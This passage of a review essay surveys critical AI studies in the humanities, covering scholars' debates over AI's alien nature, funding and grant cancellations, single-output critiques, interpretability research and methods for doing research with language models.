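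Offert analyses two technical papers, which makes his piece a direct example of the technical literacy that Raley and Rhee ask for. The subjects are the properties of neural networks and "attention", the mechanism that allows a language model to use the context of a word. In the sentence "The tulip drooped because it was dry", the model has to connect "it" with "tulip". It computes a query vector for "it", and a key vector and a value vector for each word it can draw on. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values:

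Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values arranged in grids, d is the length of a key vector, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. If "tulip" has a large weight, the new vector for "it" will contain a lot of information from "tulip".

The weights record which words bear on which others, so a literary critic may see something like close reading here. But GPT-3 repeats the operation many times in each of its ninety-six layers, so one set of weights explains very little of the final output. Another reason for caution comes from research showing that changes to a picture too slight for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. This suggests that the network does not rely on the same features as a human viewer.

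Dhaliwal relates critical AI to the wider social and political criticism of technology, and Stark relates it to ethics. These approaches can lead to different questions about the same system. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, an ethicist may ask whether it treats them fairly. A political critic may be more interested in why the employer has so much power over them, and would still ask this if the software were perfectly fair.

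### Is there anything alien about AI?

The strongest disagreements are in the six short statements that Raley and Rhee collected in their appendix. David Berry, of the University of Sussex, rejects the idea that AI has a "life force" or an "alien" nature. He considers this magical thinking, which makes the unknown seem wonderful and shows a poor understanding of the history and economics of computation. He thinks AI serves the needs of capitalism, above all by separating control from execution. A delivery company, for example, can put its decisions into an app and leave drivers to carry them out. Berry wants scholars to ask who owns the "means of cognition", and to change AI as well as interpret it.

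Luciana Parisi of Duke University thinks that the humanities have been too eager to deny what is alien in machines. She argues that they see machines "through the eyes of the master" and so protect the idea of a self-determining human subject, an idea she associates with racial capitalism and the exclusion of women and queer people. She thinks the "senseless" processing in machine learning might open up other kinds of thought. Hers is the most radical of the statements and the hardest to follow. Berry would want to know how a system that a company owns and trains on human records would escape the order she describes, and Parisi does not explain this.

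M. Beatrice Fazi, also at Sussex, asks whether computation might be a mode of thought because of its own logical and mathematical character, whether or not it resembles anything in a brain. Berry warns against treating mathematical formalisation as the best account of thinking, and Fazi's project at least risks this, though she does not rank machine thought above human thought. Fazi and Berry could both be right, since a company can own and profit from a system that works in an unfamiliar way. When Hayles calls an AI's mind "profoundly alien" to human know-how, she also means that it works differently, not that it stands outside society.

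Caroline Bassett of Cambridge agrees with Berry that the stakes are political, but she does not want to reduce them to economics. She thinks scholars must also examine the new forms of agency and knowledge that AI brings. Her main target is the promise that technology will deliver abundance and equality "sometime soon", and one of her remedies is to recover forgotten histories of people who criticised or refused it.

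Orit Halpern, of the Technische Universität Dresden, goes back to a 1945 essay in which the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in individual minds. No central planner could collect it all, so Hayek relied on the market to coordinate it. Halpern sees the same criticism of central reason behind layered neural networks, where no single unit contains the answer. She adds that many people who reject Hayek's politics also like the idea of networked, collective intelligence.

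Her comparison is a useful warning to critics who assume that decentralised systems support their aims. But it only partly fits GPT-3, because OpenAI gathered the scattered knowledge of millions of people into one model and kept control of it. That is closer to the central collection of knowledge that Hayek thought impossible.

Colin Milburn of the University of California, Davis, is more concerned with teaching. He thinks that forbidding AI is not enough, because students will live in a world where it is "used for everything". He wants teachers to explain how models form inferences and where their biases come from, and then go "beyond critique" by helping students produce better knowledge with AI. This practical advice fits the editors' call for hands-on work. But Milburn treats the spread of AI as settled, a habit Goodlad had objected to in *PMLA*, and he gives little attention to the refusals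 that Bassett wants to recover. A class could follow his advice and still discuss when not to use the software.

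## How have other scholars used and criticised the work?

Leonard (2024) took his definition of critical AI from Raley and Rhee for *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, a survey of who funds research in the field in the United States. He prepared the survey for a research centre at UC Santa Barbara, where Raley teaches, so it is weak evidence of how far the definition had spread. It does show how the definition works when someone has to use it to decide which projects to include.

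Leonard leaves out the AI institutes that the National Science Foundation funds, even those that involve social scientists. He objects that they ask how AI can do social good but never whether it can. One of them, for example, studies how policymakers can foster trust in AI systems, and Leonard thinks distrust might be the better outcome. His standard is stricter than Raley and Rhee's definition because it in effect also requires a willingness to doubt that AI can do good. A project on fostering trust could still meet their definition by studying AI as an assemblage, a concept, an ideology and a *dispositif*.

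Leonard also worries about the word "AI". Raley and Rhee use it as a metonym, like "Hollywood", and he accepts that this works for now. But he expects the term to become less useful as the money and publicity around it grow, and asks for "technospecificity". Scholars could start by writing "transformer-based language models are" instead of "AI is". (A transformer is the kind of neural network that GPT models use.) For instance, Hayles's point about learning only from text holds for GPT-3 but not for AI in general.

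### Money for AI centres

Leonard points out that critical AI scholars often argue that AI is less revolutionary than its promoters claim, yet rely on public excitement about it for their funding. In 2024 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, awarded $2.72 million to five new research centres on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, at UC Davis, Bard College, North Carolina State, Oklahoma and Richmond. Each was to receive about $500,000 over three years. Colin Milburn, who wrote one of the statements in the special issue, was to direct the Davis centre.

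The political risk proved more immediate than the end of an AI boom. On April 2, 2025, the NEH terminated Oklahoma's grant of $498,129, explaining in its letter that it was redirecting money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". Hunter Heyck, who led the project, told the student newspaper OU Daily that the university had lost three annual conferences on AI and society, the first planned for that October. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Richmond lost its grant before its centre had opened.

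These were among more than 1,400 grants that the agency cancelled that month. On May 7, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and that the officials behind them had no legal authority to make them, according to CBS News. By the end of June the NEH was offering to reinstate the grants, as Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026) reported. The reinstated money could pay for future work, but the offer came too late for Oklahoma's 2025 conference.

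The field also received money from the private Mellon Foundation. Leonard records that in 2023 it gave $1.3 million to a network of Atlanta universities and $1.2 million to Lake Forest College.

### Code, chips and closed systems

Leonard expects research on microchips or model architecture to stay useful for longer than research on how the media talk about AI. The media scholar Lisa Parks raises a similar point in *AI Mania*. She quotes Raley and Rhee's definition and their call for first-hand expertise, then asks why codes and algorithms attract humanities scholars more than motherboards and microchips do.

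Parks leaves the question open. One likely reason is that code is a kind of writing. A literary scholar can download GPT-2's code, quote it and argue about it, whereas studying a chip factory requires travel, permission and some knowledge of engineering. Raley and Rhee do cite research on mining and energy, but their examples of technical literacy are notebooks and software repositories.

Parks also asks what scholars can study when they have limited expertise and companies withhold access. Her two main examples suggest different answers. In 2023 developers at Fable Studio generated an episode of *South Park* with GPT-4 and with image models they had trained on pictures of 1,200 characters and 600 backgrounds. They described their method in an article, which scholars can study along with the episode and the relevant copyright rules and actors' contracts.

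The other example is Gotham, software that Palantir sells to armed forces for monitoring conflict zones. Parks describes its interface and quotes Palantir's website. This evidence is enough to analyse how Palantir presents war to its customers, but not to determine how often the software misidentifies a target.

### Judging a model by one output

Two of the issue's own contributors, Offert and Dhaliwal, make a more detailed criticism in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2025), first circulated in November 2024 and revised the following March. They cite Raley and Rhee for an overview of the field, but argue that its many projects have no shared method and that scholars have mostly carried over the methods of their home disciplines. They include themselves in this criticism and thank Raley and Hayles for conversations about it.

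They first criticise the habit of typing something into a model, getting a silly answer and treating it as a verdict on the technology. They call this "humanities red teaming", after the security practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Their best example is the extra fingers that image generators used to put on human hands. Even a request for "a perfect human hand with five fingers" could produce too many, because the model did not process "five fingers" as a repetition of what "perfect human hand" already implied. Critics gave this fault a lot of weight. One academic project even used it in studying the authenticity of war photographs, where a hand with the wrong number of fingers might well be real. Developers have since fixed the fault, and criticism that depended on it has lost most of its force.

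A single output would be poor evidence even if nobody had fixed anything, because these models pick their outputs according to probabilities. Suppose a model makes a mistake 2% of the time and a critic tries it 50 times. If the tries are independent, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a model makes mistakes 2% of the time, a critic who tries it fifty times has about a 64% chance of getting an embarrassing screenshot. If it made mistakes 10% of the time, the chance would be over 99%, but the screenshot might look exactly the same. The screenshot shows that the model can fail, but gives very little evidence of how often. Fifty correct answers would not establish the error rate either, since the 2% model has a 36% chance of producing them. Real tries may not be independent, because fifty versions of the same question can all fail for the same reason.

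Offert and Dhaliwal trace the habit partly to a careless reading of Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This is a statement about many conversations, and one conversation cannot confirm or refute it. (Their paraphrase seems to reverse the odds, giving the machine the 70%.)

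They ask critics only to remember that even the best anecdote is a sample, and do not want humanities scholars to copy engineers' benchmarks. They scorn experiments in which people choose between two small pictures on a laboratory screen and researchers then claim to have shown that machines can make art.

This is a sound rule for claims about what a model usually does, but one case is enough to support some other claims. The schoolteacher in Raley and Rhee's introduction, who lost a job because of an unexplained automated decision, was treated unjustly no matter how rarely the system failed. The criticism also doesn't apply to all the work the field depends on. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* compared error rates across groups of people, which is the kind of evidence Offert and Dhaliwal find missing elsewhere.

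### How black is the box?

Offert and Dhaliwal also object to calling AI models black boxes. They accept that it is hard to work out what a neural network does from its numbers alone, but they argue that engineers usually build a new model from several parts with a known history, often including whole earlier models. Critics who ignore this history can only compare inputs with outputs, and end up with what Offert and Dhaliwal call folk theories, which seem to work but have little to do with the technology.

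Offert and Dhaliwal think the idea of AI as a black box survives because it is useful. It lets companies present their products as mysterious and powerful, and gives critics something frightening to criticise. It also helps researchers in explainable AI, whose tools would be less valuable if there were nothing to explain. Raley and Rhee had already made fun of the "performative wonder" around AlphaGo, so the two pairs of scholars differ little here. But Raley and Rhee also treated cybernetics as the ancestor of AI that literary scholars know best, and Offert and Dhaliwal blame the field's dependence on cybernetics for its attachment to the black box.

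Other scholars defend the idea. Seth Perlow, a professor of English at Georgetown, wrote in *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024) that a large model has too many parameters for anyone to interpret them directly. Perlow calls the parameters "terra incognita" and compares one research technique, which removes part of a model to see what stops working, to learning about the brain from a man who had an iron rod driven through his skull.

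Later research suggests that both sides overstated their case. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic released *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the model from components that correspond more closely to recognisable concepts, and traced how these components affected one another.

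In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Components for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the second line. Normally, it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" component, it wrote a different line ending with "habit". The model therefore had a rhyme ready in advance and wrote the line to reach it. Neither a critic who saw only the finished couplet nor a historian who knew where every part of the model came from could have known this.

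The parameters are therefore not entirely unknown, but the researchers found their method satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also worked for the company that owned the model. Most humanities scholars can't look inside Claude, which raises Parks's question about access again. Company policy may prevent them from examining the model even where it is scientifically possible.

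### Stacks and pipelines

The remaining fault that Offert and Dhaliwal describe is treating an AI system as a fixed stack of parts, in which an algorithm turns an input into an output, so a bad output reveals something wrong with the algorithm. They associate this reasoning with Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. They do not dispute Noble's conclusions about racism, which other kinds of research support, but they question whether a critic can still reach such conclusions in the same way. This is because companies constantly test different versions of a service on different users, so two people who type the same words at the same time may be using different systems.

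They suggest thinking of "pipelines" instead. A university's chatbot might search a database of regulations, pass the results to a language model that another company runs, and then send the draft through a filter. If a student gets a wrong answer about a deadline, the database may be out of date, the search may have missed the right page, the model may have misread it, or the filter may have cut a sentence. The university could also replace any of these parts next month. A critic who blames "the algorithm" has not said what went wrong. Describing the system as a pipeline does not identify the fault either, but it suggests which parts to check.

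### Agre's example and the missing procedure

Offert and Dhaliwal turn to Phil Agre for a better way of working. Agre trained as an AI researcher and became a critic of the field's assumptions. He called his approach "critical technical practice". *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (2025) describes its aim as making familiar technical ideas look strange, so that researchers notice assumptions they have been repeating out of habit.

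In his own work in the 1980s, for example, Agre used a criticism of AI to design a different kind of program. Many AI researchers then assumed that people act by making a plan and carrying it out. Agre thought this was a poor description of everyday life, where people mostly respond to what is in front of them. To test this criticism, he and David Chapman wrote a program that played a video game by reacting to the changing situation instead of planning its moves in advance. Researchers in human-computer interaction have since taken up this approach, for instance to find where software that classifies emotions fails.

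Raley and Rhee similarly ask scholars to "think from within" machine learning. They also ask for technical literacy and new critical methods, so they did not overlook the problem. But they set out no common procedure, so two scholars could follow their advice, experiment with the same model, and get results that nobody could compare.

Offert and Dhaliwal don't supply a procedure either. They recommend openness to technical disciplines, close reading of whole systems and a willingness to discuss method. Critics who quote a model could start by giving its version, the date, the prompt and settings, and how many times they ran it. This wouldn't apply to Slater's history of early computer poetry, which is one reason to doubt that the whole field needs a single method. It may only need agreed standards for particular kinds of evidence.

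### Raley's later work

By 2024, Raley had become less confident about some of the 2023 proposals. *AI and the University as a Service*, her 2024 essay with Matthew Kirschenbaum of the University of Maryland, introduces a group of essays in *PMLA* that grew out of a seminar at that year's MLA convention. Kirschenbaum and Raley say they have often argued for new literacies and for collaboration with computer scientists, and will do so again, but they no longer think such arguments are adequate to the situation. They do not list the 2023 introduction among their works cited, although a note names Rhee, Offert, Dhaliwal and Berry among the many people whose ideas informed the essay.

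Kirschenbaum and Raley think language itself is part of what has changed. Large language models work with tokens, which are often pieces of words. One common way of making them, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into one unit, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. "Th" becomes a unit because it is frequent in English, not because it means anything. Kirschenbaum and Raley find this more unfamiliar than the rest of the technology, since linguists and critics have never had much reason to divide language this way.

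Their larger worry is that universities will become a service run by outside companies. They imagine a firm that offers to operate the cameras in a lecture hall, trains its models on the recordings and later sells the university access to those models. They also mention real arrangements, such as Arizona State University's partnership with OpenAI, announced in January 2024, but that deal shows a university buying AI services, which is only part of the cycle they fear.

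Kirschenbaum and Raley also criticise what they call "copyright fundamentalism". They share writers' anger at companies that trained models on pirated books, but think copyright claims treat culture as private property. They prefer public collections of training data. Perlow, replying to them in the same issue of *PMLA*, goes further and asks how training a model differs in principle from a person reading books in a library and leaving with the knowledge.

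Both views are in some tension with the earlier praise for Dinkins. A public archive lets strangers build on its contents, whereas Dinkins's family decided what would happen to its own words. Scholars who oppose OpenAI's use of the web may therefore want opposite remedies.

Perlow also thinks that much criticism of AI's environmental impact repeats older arguments about technology. He cites an estimate that producing a quarter-pound hamburger takes about as much water as 17,000 ChatGPT queries. The comparison helps show the scale of one person's use in early 2024, but it is less helpful to people living near a data centre, where the effects of everybody's queries are concentrated.

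### What "critical" means

Jennifer Sano-Franchini, who studies writing and technology at West Virginia University, begins *What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?* (2026) by citing reports of pollution from 35 gas turbines at a data centre in Memphis, close to the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. She argues that nobody can take a critical approach to generative AI while ignoring facts like these.

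Sano-Franchini does not discuss Raley and Rhee, but she examines two other definitions of "critical" from 2023. In a blog post on AI literacy, Maha Bali includes scepticism, attention to social justice and inequality, and checking for possible harms and inaccurate output. In the introduction to the first issue of the journal *Critical AI*, Lauren Goodlad draws on a dictionary entry to describe critical thinking as forming a judgement through the rational analysis of evidence. Sano-Franchini values Bali's attention to inequality but finds both definitions too broad, since people who use a chatbot at work already check its answers and adjust their prompts. She calls those functional skills and reserves "critical" for work in the tradition of the Frankfurt School, a group of twentieth-century social theorists who wanted to change the social order as well as describe it.

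By this standard, being able to navigate a software repository is not critical in itself. Raley and Rhee would probably agree, because they pair technical literacy with the study of capital and history. Milburn's advice to help students produce better knowledge with AI is harder to reconcile with her view, because she has trouble seeing how any policy that makes students use generative AI could be critical.

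Sano-Franchini's definition is clear, but it builds a political commitment into the name of the field, so someone who studied the same evidence and concluded that a system was worth having might not count as working in the field. She also weakens her case by claiming that these technologies are not improving. Offert and Dhaliwal had already described the correction of extra fingers in AI-generated images, and models have improved greatly since.

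### Using language models as a method

David Berry, who wrote one of the issue's sharpest statements about capitalism, has come closest to setting out a procedure. In *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (March 2025), he called for methods that would examine an image generator's training data, mathematics, interface, labour and style together. In *AI Sprints* (December 2025), he proposed a way of doing research with language models. He draws on Agre in the later article but doesn't cite Raley and Rhee in either, so the resemblance to their call for hands-on work is not evidence of influence.

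An AI sprint is a research session of one to five days. The researcher chooses the question and the theory, then asks a model to turn the material into something people can check, such as a table of themes or a set of coded extracts. The researcher looks for mistakes and omissions, revises the prompt and tries again, keeping a record of the prompts and failures.

Berry mainly fears that researchers will let the model do the interpreting. If a sociologist asks it to sort interviews about insecure work, it might produce categories such as "financial stress" and "work-life balance". These sound reasonable, but they may come from management literature and leave out questions about power that the sociologist meant to ask. A faulty interpretation can be harder to notice than faulty code, which usually fails in an obvious way.

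He bases the method largely on his experience building one educational program with Google's Gemini. The model lost track of versions and restored features he had rejected, and the project became hard to manage at about 1,000 lines of code. That limit is out of date, since coding agents now handle much larger programs, but the warning about interpretation does not depend on it.

In a footnote, Berry suggests having one model give another the same prompt many times and charting how the answers vary. Researchers could also repeat this with successive versions of a model to see what its developers had changed. He doesn't mention Offert and Dhaliwal, but this method would answer their complaint about single outputs quite directly. A person would still have to decide which differences between the answers mattered.
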